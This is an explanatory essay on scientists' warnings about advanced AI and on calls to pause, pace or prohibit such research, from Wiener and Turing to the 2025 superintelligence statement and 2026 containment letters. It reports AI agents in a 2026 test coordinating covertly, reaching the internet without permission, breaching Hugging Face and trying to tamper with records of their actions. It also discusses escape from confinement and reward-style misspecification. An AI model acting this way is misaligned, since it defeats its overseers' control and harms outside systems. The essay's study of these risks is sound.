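# Scientists' warnings about advanced AI and the question of off-limits research

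## What it means to put research off limits

Since the early days of computing, some scientists have warned that machines might one day act in ways their makers could not correct. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this worry in the mid-twentieth century. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies present-day AI, raise it today and have gone further by calling for a ban. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 Hinton joined a group of scientists and public figures calling for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the statement, which Bengio also signed.

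The request fits poorly with the way scientists and governments have mostly talked about research since the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime science, gave that outlook its best-known form in a report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), which described science as "a largely unexplored hinterland" and insisted on preserving freedom of inquiry. His office had overseen the Manhattan Project, yet his summary proposes no limits on what scientists may investigate. He accepted that some wartime results had to stay secret, and he wanted a board of Army, Navy and civilian members to choose which ones to release. Bush would therefore restrict the spread of some knowledge but not the search for it. The signatories of 2025 want to intervene earlier. One of them, the actor Stephen Fry, called superintelligence "a frontier too far" in the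 institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are general-purpose, meaning they can handle many kinds of task. At the core of each is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The network learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that when the network makes mistakes on these examples, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to improve its performance. These connection strengths are called weights. A finished model consists of a very large file of weights and some code to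 run it.

To do this, a developer needs data, good algorithms and computing resources ("compute"). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take about three years to do that many. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

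Developers first train a model at length on huge collections of text and other material, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves and sharpens particular skills, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a high score. Next, the developer tests the model for both useful and dangerous abilities. Finally, the developer may release it, either as an online service or by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall after publication. Developers learn what a model can do largely by building it and then testing it, but the tests are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that test results do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

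Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop a system. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a system that beats every mathematician but does nothing else remarkable would not qualify. The organisers' introduction to the 2025 statement, quoted in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, has nearly the same wording. The press release's definition covers only "most" cognitive tasks, a lower threshold that developers would reach sooner.

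### What a rule can forbid

"Research" covers several activities, and a rule can forbid one of them while allowing the rest. The sociologist Joanna Kempner used part of this distinction in interviews about work that scientists avoid. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, describe asking each researcher for a notorious example from their field and then asking whether the problem was the question, the methods or the findings. For technologies, a rule can also stop people from making a thing or from applying what they have learned.

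Sometimes people object to a question being studied at all. A drug researcher told Kempner and colleagues about a proposed study of marijuana's effects on sexual behaviour. A congressman heard of it and introduced a bill that in effect held up the budget of the US National Institutes of Health until the agency agreed not to fund the study.

Ethics review mostly concerns method. American institutions that receive federal money must submit studies of human subjects to a review board, which may reject a procedure, such as deceiving participants, without objecting to the research question. In many countries, the law on human cloning restricts what researchers may make. Biologists can still study how embryos develop, as long as they don't produce a cloned person.

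Restrictions on publishing come later still, when the experiment is over and the researchers know the result. In 2003, after an outcry over a paper on the synthesis of poliovirus, a group of journal editors declared that an editor may sometimes conclude that publishing a paper would do more harm than good. Restrictions on application allow research to be done and published but limit how the results are used. Kempner's interviewees mentioned race-norming, the practice of adjusting scores on competency tests by the test-taker's race, which statisticians may study freely but employers may not use.

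*The Problems with Forbidding Science* (Marchant and Pope, 2009) distinguishes incidental restrictions, which govern the time or place of research, from substantive ones, which single out a type of research. Requiring a laboratory to install better air filters is incidental, while a ban on developing superintelligence anywhere is substantive and needs a much stronger justification.

Rules differ too in how much they stop and for how long, and public argument about AI often blurs the words for this.

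| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | A halt for a fixed, short period | A company stops one kind of training for two weeks |
| Moratorium | A halt meant to be temporary, lasting until a stated condition holds or a review ends it | Biologists' moratorium on recombinant DNA work in the 1970s |
| Prohibition | A legal ban, permanent or with conditions for lifting it | Laws against human cloning |
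| Pacing | Slowing development by rule without stopping it | A compulsory wait between one generation of models and the next |
| Red line | A specific capability or use that nobody may ever develop or allow | An agreement never to let AI launch nuclear weapons |

The table's example of a pause comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which announced in August 2026 that it had temporarily slowed the growth of its models, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Kempner and colleagues write that a moratorium, besides marking off an area of work for a time, reassures the public that scientists can restrain themselves, and so helps scientists fend off outside regulation.

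The 2025 statement calls for a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition could end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says in the press release that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description understates the proposal, because development would be illegal until both conditions were met, just as under a permanent ban, and public buy-in has nothing to do with safety engineering. The proposal differs from a moratorium mainly because a moratorium presumes that the work will resume.

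### Forbidden knowledge, information hazards and dual use

Arguments about off-limits science often turn on the phrase "forbidden knowledge", which comes from the story of Eve and the tree in Genesis. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) took the phrase to mean that there are things people should not know, and identified several grounds for this view. The only way to get the knowledge may be intolerable, as with Nazi experiments on human beings. The knowledge may also look too dangerous to possess, or a religious, moral or secular authority may prohibit it.

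By 2011 Kempner and colleagues had settled on a definition of off-limits knowledge as knowledge "considered too sensitive, dangerous, or taboo to produce", and they stressed how unstable the category is. One microbiologist told them that nobody in their right mind would write a grant proposal on the genetics of race, but by the time the article came out, Kempner and colleagues had to add a footnote pointing to active research on the subject.

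In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), the German ethicist Thilo Hagendorff applied the phrase "forbidden knowledge" to AI, changing it slightly to cover knowledge too dangerous to be produced *or shared*. He held that attempts to restrict foundational research in the field go wrong because its methods serve countless purposes. He would at most restrict very specific strands of applied research, and even that troubled him. In practice, nearly all his limits apply to how researchers share what they have found.

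He proposed five criteria for deciding whether to publish: how large the potential harm is, how soon it could occur, how easily outsiders could get the knowledge, how much skill they would need, and how far anyone has foreseen or could notice its misuse. He also pointed out that publication comes in degrees. A team can release a bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, a trained model, source code or a finished product, and each step lowers the skill needed to misuse the work. It can also release things in stages or only to selected recipients. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February and ending with the full model in November, while it watched for misuse.

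Hagendorff calls forbidden knowledge similar to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "information hazard", but the two concepts differ. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these risks partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can work out alone, such as that a fission reaction could power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when merely drawing attention to published facts raises the risk.

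None of this implies that anyone should suppress information. Bostrom's catalogue includes spoilers and embarrassing disclosures, and he expressly leaves open how the harms compare with the benefits. An information hazard is a risk, whereas information is forbidden only if some person or community has judged it out of bounds. That judgement can be wrong, or concern something harmless. Taboos on studying the paranormal, for example, protect psychologists' reputations and aren't thought to prevent a catastrophe.

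Dual-use research is work whose results can be used for both good and harm. This covers much of science, including most of machine learning, and almost all of it is rightly permitted. The label is a reason for regulators to look more closely at a piece of research, but it is little help in deciding what to do next.

### What working scientists say they avoid

Kempner's interviews are among the few attempts to find out how limits on research operate day to day. The team first planned a survey, but dropped the idea after ten pilot interviews in fields from physics to criminology, because few researchers could easily recall deciding not to pursue something, or say why. So in 2002 and 2003 Kempner held longer interviews, of 30 to 45 minutes, nearly all by telephone. The team approached 95 academics, mostly chosen at random from highly ranked American departments, reached 76 and completed 41 interviews.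 The interviewees were ten sociologists, nine microbiologists, nine drug and alcohol researchers, six neuroscientists, six industrial psychologists and only one computer scientist.

In a study that Kempner and colleagues reported in 2005, respondents discussed a well-known controversy in their field, then whether their own work had ever been a target and whether they or a colleague had shied away from a topic. Nearly half felt constrained by formal controls such as regulations and university or journal guidelines, though they generally thought these gave important protection, even when they disliked a particular policy. To the researchers' surprise, respondents felt most affected by informal limits, the unwritten rules that a scientist may discover only after breaking one. Of the respondents, 42% described attempts to censure their own work. Some had chosen yeast or mice over dogs for fear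 of animal rights activists.

The interviews ended with four statements to agree or disagree with, and the answers do not form a consistent philosophy. Twenty-eight of the 41 scientists agreed that scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal, moral and social implications. Twenty-three agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how, so at least ten agreed with both statements. A large majority, however, accepted limits on how research is done but not on what it may find. Thirty-six thought a journal editor should reject a paper whose data came from unethical methods, and 37 thought an editor should *not* reject one because its results would clash with social norms.

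One microbiologist offered an unwritten rule of a different sort: "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen." The prohibited act there is to make something. (How well that rule has held up in virus research is a matter for the history of such restrictions.)

The authors warn that their figures do not generalise, because they picked fields where they expected trouble. The interviews are also more than twenty years old, and one computer scientist cannot speak for AI. More fundamentally, people cannot report on questions that never occurred to them. One conclusion that still bears directly on a legal ban is that formal rules bias science in a way that outsiders can see and politicians can change, while informal rules leave few traces. A ban would add to the many restrictions that already operate in science without a vote or a written rule.

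### A recipe, a classifier and a superintelligent system

A recipe for a weapon, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb (one of Bostrom's examples of a data hazard), does harm only if someone with the will and the means follows it. Secrecy helps because it reduces the number of people who might use the recipe. A limit on publishing is therefore the natural response, and Hagendorff's questions about access and skill are the right ones to ask. But secrecy can backfire, because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who detects an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

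A harder case is software that infers sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang demonstrated such a classifier in 2018 and warned that their findings exposed a threat to the safety and privacy of gay men and women. They published anyway, arguing that silence would keep people from protecting themselves and lawmakers from responding. John Leuner carried out a replication the next year and published his results, but did not disclose the source of his photographs. Hagendorff cites the episode as a reason for more caution in publishing.

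Here the finding and the tool are nearly the same thing, and the danger comes mostly from using it. A police force that persecutes gay people could use the classifier immediately, even if it were inaccurate, because officers who believe its output will act on it. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it would miss the harm done by an inaccurate classifier. A sensible rule might let the researchers study their question but withhold the trained model and make it illegal to use such software on anyone. The rule probably wouldn't restrain a hostile government, but it would at least target the right activity.

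A superintelligent system could cause harm without anyone misusing a published paper. Bostrom treats artificial intelligence separately from ordinary information systems because the threat would come from the system's own ingenuity and agency. He argues that a superintelligence able to communicate with its keepers only by text might still hack or talk its way out of confinement. His typology of information hazards includes this threat only under "development hazards", the general heading for knowledge that leads to dangerous technology. If the worry is sound, the experiment itself would be dangerous, even if the developers meant well and kept their work secret. Whether such a system would escape control is much disputed.

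Under Hagendorff's criteria, scarce skill and restricted access make misuse less likely, because fewer people can turn the knowledge into a weapon. But the danger from superintelligence would arise in the leading laboratories, which have the rarest skills and the tightest access. Secrecy might even increase that danger by keeping outside experts from spotting a mistake.

OpenAI has already faced a milder version of the problem. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The company slowed down that August after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that an unreleased model might have reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused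 AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company then adopted procedures under which automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or test. This case does not involve superintelligence, but it shows a developer accepting that it may have to stop training a model well before release.

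The pattern also appears outside AI. Silk (2019), in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research*, describes lumps of human brain tissue, grown from stem cells, that developed spontaneous brain waves like those of premature babies. The fear was that the tissue might become sentient. Nobody feared the resulting knowledge, which might help against Alzheimer's disease. The philosophical paper *Are There Things Which We Should Not Know?* states the general principle that the decision to begin research carries moral weight when starting it would itself create circumstances that threaten something of value.

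The familiar arguments about dangerous truths apply only partly to a ban on building a superintelligent system. Much of that debate, from John Stuart Mill's defence of open discussion to Philip Kitcher's doubts about research that could harm disadvantaged groups, concerns what happens once people believe something. The ban does not directly forbid anyone to believe or say anything. Several of Kempner's interviewees also distinguished between knowledge and its uses, and one said of knowledge, "What you do with it is something else." That is a fair defence for a scientist whose finding stays in a journal until somebody uses it, but a poor one for the builders of a system who must switch it on to find out what it does.

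The separation between making and knowing has limits. Developers learn what a model can do mainly by training it, so a rule against making a model also prevents them from learning whatever training it would have taught them, including things that might have made later systems safer. Such a rule could still allow theoretical work on how a superintelligence might behave, since that work makes nothing dangerous. A paper showing how to reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute falls in between, because it adds to knowledge but also enables more people to build a dangerous system. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, its weights are a data hazard because others can copy the file and run it.

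## What scientists have warned and what they asked for

Most of the scientists who have warned about AI did not ask for a halt, though people often cite them as if they all had. Some only described a danger, and others wanted the work to continue with more care. A few asked people to avoid some kind of work altogether, but they disagreed about which work and whether it should ever resume.

### Wiener and Turing

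In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter from Norbert Wiener under the title "A Scientist Rebels". Wiener had spent part of the war working on automatic aiming for anti-aircraft guns and had developed a prototype, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener (1947) replied that the man could apply to the government organisation that owned the paper, but that he would not supply it himself. Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously sought it, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki he no longer thought that doing so was necessarily innocent. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

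Wiener refused to share his paper because he feared that people would use missiles to kill civilians, a concern that has little to do with machines escaping control. The knowledge he withheld already existed. He wanted other scientists to know of his decision so that they could make their own, but he did not ask them to follow him. In the American socialist weekly *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, since the aircraft company could get the paper from the government, and added that Wiener recognised this himself.

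A year later Wiener was more pessimistic about what refusals could achieve. In a passage of his book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new techniques of automatic control, and that if the scrupulous ones withdrew, the work would pass to the most irresponsible engineers. He thought the best they could do was explain to the public where the work was heading and keep their own research as far from war as possible. Ever since, people have responded to proposals to restrict AI by arguing that someone worse will do the work anyway.

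Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, described a different danger in 1951. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk to a discussion society in Manchester, he supposed that machines could learn from experience as people do. They would then soon outstrip human abilities, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded. Turing expected intellectuals to oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, and he compared the likely resistance with the religious intolerance of Galileo's day. He didn't propose stopping or slowing the work. The talk had little effect at the time because no journal printed it until 1996. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors cited it in 2026 as an early source for the idea that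 machines would design their own successors.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, Wiener argued against the belief that a machine can never surprise the people who built it (Wiener, 1960). A draughts program had already learned to beat its designer. He also warned that a learning machine may act so fast that its operators understand a mistake only after the damage is done. In that case, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

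One of Wiener's examples was a machine trained on war games. If the rules for scoring victory in the game differ from what a country actually wants, he wrote, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the country's survival. He compared this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the passage. Researchers now call this kind of mismatch the alignment problem. Wiener urged care, above all in imagining beforehand where a new machine might lead, but he didn't ask for an end to research on learning machines.

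Arthur Samuel of IBM, who designed the draughts program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and produces only what people have put into it. The exchange changed no policy, but it set out much of the disagreement that continues today.

### Weizenbaum, Joy and Rees

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the first prominent computer scientist to argue that some AI research should not be done at all. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he named two kinds of project that researchers should either refuse or approach with the utmost caution.

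Weizenbaum called projects of the first kind "simply obscene". They included connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and any plan to let a machine take over a human role that depends on respect, understanding or love. Projects of the second kind had side effects that nobody could reverse or fully foresee. He argued that scientists should leave these alone unless they met a pressing human need that nothing else could readily meet. His example was automatic speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was funding. He suspected that governments listened to so few telephone calls partly because listening took so much labour, and that a machine that understood speech would remove that obstacle.

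Weizenbaum's call to stop had no end date, but he addressed it to the consciences of scientists and teachers and proposed no law. It is a precedent for treating some AI research as off limits, but a poor one for the fear of superintelligence, because he was not worried about machines taking over. Researchers kept working on speech recognition, which is now on nearly every phone. His worry about surveillance was reasonable, but his test would also have ruled out a technology that many disabled people rely on, because nobody in 1976 could have shown that the need was pressing and could not be met another way.

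Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He included intelligent machines in robotics. He argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, whereas small groups might one day use these technologies with little more than knowledge. He also feared that the products might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be powerful enough to support robots that might replace humanity.

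Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and he wanted a similar system of inspection, extended to private companies. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Of all the well-known warnings, this one comes closest to asking for knowledge itself to be forbidden, since Joy wanted to limit inquiry as well as the making of dangerous things. The essay provoked much discussion, but nobody relinquished the fields he named, and the US government started a national programme to fund nanotechnology the same year.

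The astronomer Martin Rees took Joy's fears seriously but did not accept his proposed solution. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees put the odds that civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. He was mainly concerned about biological accidents and bioterrorism, though he also discussed superintelligent machines and physics experiments with a tiny chance of destroying everything. Rees doubted that a ban on a line of research would hold even if every national academy and government agreed to it. He wanted scientists to justify such risks to the public before taking them. In 2012 he co-founded a centre at Cambridge to study threats to human survival.

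### A newspaper article in 2014

Two years after that, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a short article for the British newspaper *The Independent*, prompted by a Hollywood film about a superhuman computer. They wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", but that it might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They said the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was studying the problem seriously.

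They wanted more research on safety. Within a year the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found, organised an open letter on research priorities that Hawking and Russell both signed, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the institute ten million dollars for grants. The request largely succeeded, perhaps because nobody had to give anything up to meet it.

The three who were still alive in 2025 had asked only for preparation when superhuman AI looked distant, but by then they no longer thought this was enough. Tegmark was president of the institute when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Russell and Wilczek signed the call.

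### The six-month pause

OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

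"Pause Giant AI Experiments", a 2023 open letter, warned of harms ranging from propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking that systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They said they were not asking for a halt to AI research in general. They cited limits on human cloning and on research that makes viruses more dangerous, among other precedents.

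The length of the proposed halt is less clear than the headline suggests. The phrase "at least" left the end open, and the signatories also wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive, which no fixed period could guarantee. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped a pause would create the political will for the rest. In the terms used for other restrictions on science, the institute asked for a pause but had a moratorium in mind.

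Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several campaigning organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Some later hedged their support, and the institute found that pranksters had added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. The institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and the total later passed 31,000. The totals reflect the letter's popularity, but not how many people supported each of its demands.

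Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced that Bengio, who founded the Quebec AI institute, had signed. Hinton, who left Google that spring so that he could speak more openly about the dangers, had not. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, quotes his reason for not signing: "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't." Wiener had made the same argument in 1948. Hinton doubted the chances of a pause more than he objected to the idea of one.

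The pause did not happen. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, but he presented this as its existing plan, and OpenAI kept adding to GPT-4. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company. No government imposed a moratorium either. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* judged that the letter had made headlines without affecting the industry's pace.

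The Future of Life Institute reported in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that by September the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. The letter probably helped to put the subject on the agenda. But ChatGPT had been attracting politicians' attention since the previous November, and the institute offered no evidence that these events would have gone differently without the letter. The institute later reported with some satisfaction in its newsletter (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both suggested a pause might be needed.

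### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. This time Hinton signed, as did Bengio.

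People with no intention of pausing AI development also signed a warning about extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with several scientists who had built famous systems. It also lists Stuart Russell, professors from Chinese universities, and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of modern cryptography. No one from Meta's leadership signed.

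That breadth was possible because the sentence commits its signatories to very little. They agreed on a harm and how seriously to take it, but they asked nobody in particular to do anything. A signatory could believe that the best way to reduce the risk was to build the technology first and carefully. The Center for AI Safety's web page *Statement on AI Risk* says the organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

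The statement worked by that modest standard, and it made extinction a respectable subject for officials. In November 2023, governments including China's met at a summit at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged in a joint declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The statement doesn't deserve all the credit for that, and the governments did not agree to stop any research. The statement is also not evidence that the heads of AI companies favour a ban.

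### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is much more direct. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is both scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public buy-in. The prohibition would therefore stay in place if scientists were satisfied but the public was not.

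A short preamble gives the reasons. It praises innovative AI tools, then notes that leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists harms including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, dignity and control, risks to national security, and possible human extinction. Only some of these depend on machines escaping human control. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still make most workers redundant or serve a dictator, which may be why the organisers did not make safety the only condition.

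Unlike the pause letter, the statement does not specify who should act, whether a laboratory, government or international body. It sets no deadline, includes no means of enforcement and mentions no existing model that developers would have to stop improving. Where the line would fall in practice is a large, separate question.

Signatories interpret the statement differently. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney who signed it, described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Russell denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, argued that any reasonable version would barely affect AI development in the next few years, because it would forbid only steps with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. His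 reading fits the wording well, but it depends on superintelligence being some years away and on someone being able to identify the dangerous steps.

They also differed on whether the ban should ever end, though a single sentence with two conditions let all of them sign. In comments Hardin collected for the launch, Bengio wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which would require systems incapable of harming people. His comment describes a goal that scientists might reach safely one day. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought creating it immoral as well as dangerous, which leaves hardly any room for lifting the ban.

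The signatories are an unusually varied group. Besides AI researchers, they include Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The organisers counted five Nobel laureates, although one, Beatrice Fihn, led a campaign that won the peace prize as an organisation. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported about 1,500 signatures soon after the launch. The institute's pages have since shown totals of 71,390 and 134,015, presumably from different dates. Most of the later signatures come from the public, so they are evidence of public support rather than scientific opinion.

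No government has adopted the prohibition, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, Common Dreams reported. The bill is a more concrete result than the pause letter produced in its first year, even though the text calling for the prohibition did not specify who should carry it out.

### Pacing and containment in 2026

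On 28 September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors published a much longer and more cautious set of requests in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses the possibility that AI systems take over the work of improving AI and compress years of progress into months or less. The group includes people who are building such systems. Olson (2026) pointed out in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic are among them.

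Chan and colleagues warn of three kinds of harm. First, new dangers could arrive faster than society can prepare for them. An AI might design a virus quickly, for example, but people would still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one by one. Second, humans could lose track of what automated researchers are doing, and a misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successors. Third, a government or company could turn a small lead into overwhelming power, which might tempt rivals to strike first. Chan and colleagues consider all of this uncertain, and they also expect large benefits, including medical cures that could come years or decades earlier.

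The scientists address their requests to policymakers, including heads of government, and mostly phrase them as steps policymakers "should consider". They want companies to report how much of their research AI systems carry out, how fast their models are improving, and what goes wrong when they use AI internally. They also suggest that independent evaluators could test a system before a company uses it for its own research, and that auditors could work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Companies use their strongest systems internally first, so without such access governments might not notice an acceleration in AI development until it was well under way.

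The authors suggest that governments control the pace by making further development conditional on safety measures, or by limiting how much capabilities may grow in a given period. GovAI, the research organisation that published the paper, calls this a speed limit in its summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The authors also say governments should prepare ways to halt particular research jobs in data centres and to check that other countries are keeping to any future agreement. Their other proposals are preparations such as war games, emergency plans and rules to keep governments from misusing AI against their own citizens.

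All this amounts to pacing, with the means to stop held in reserve. A speed limit would let developers reach superintelligence eventually, as long as they did so slowly enough. The nearest the authors come to putting something off limits is a suggestion that countries negotiate agreements to prevent "destabilizing development and use" of highly capable systems, and they leave open what those would be. They also give reasons for restraint in regulation, which the 2025 statement does not. Delay has costs, and a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. (More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter on pacing automated development (SiliconANGLE, 2026) two months earlier.)

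Two weeks later Hinton and Bengio signed a letter about a more immediate problem. That summer OpenAI had tested the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly cut off from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and reached the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain private information, then tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Other companies later disclosed similar incidents. David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that the drafters were concerned about these escapes and had talked with people in both AI and security before writing it (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

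The letter appeared on 13 October 2026 with 463 signatures from 34 countries, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The signatories want organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks to keep them "air-gapped" at first, meaning physically or logically cut off from outside networks. An international body would then set standards for connecting them more safely. Companies would have to report every security incident in which containment failed, and the body would eventually publish the reports. If nothing changes, the signatories expect far more damaging attacks on critical infrastructure.

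They were also blunt about the companies. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This makes the letter easier for sceptics to accept, because they can want better security without believing in superintelligence. The request is also far from a ban, since a developer could train any model, however powerful, provided it kept the model isolated. In Marchant and Pope's terms, the restriction is incidental, like requiring a laboratory to fit better air filters.

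Governments have not yet acted on the letter. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* noted that six large technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House a month before, with no formal means of enforcement. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the bloc's existing AI law was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more sympathetic and had already suggested an international board to regulate the testing and release of models. Both officials spoke before the letter came out and were not responding to it.

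### Which texts ask for a halt

The table sets out the main texts in order. A dash means that the text does not ask for anything to stop.

| Text | Main harm foreseen | What should stop | For how long | Addressed to | Kind of request |
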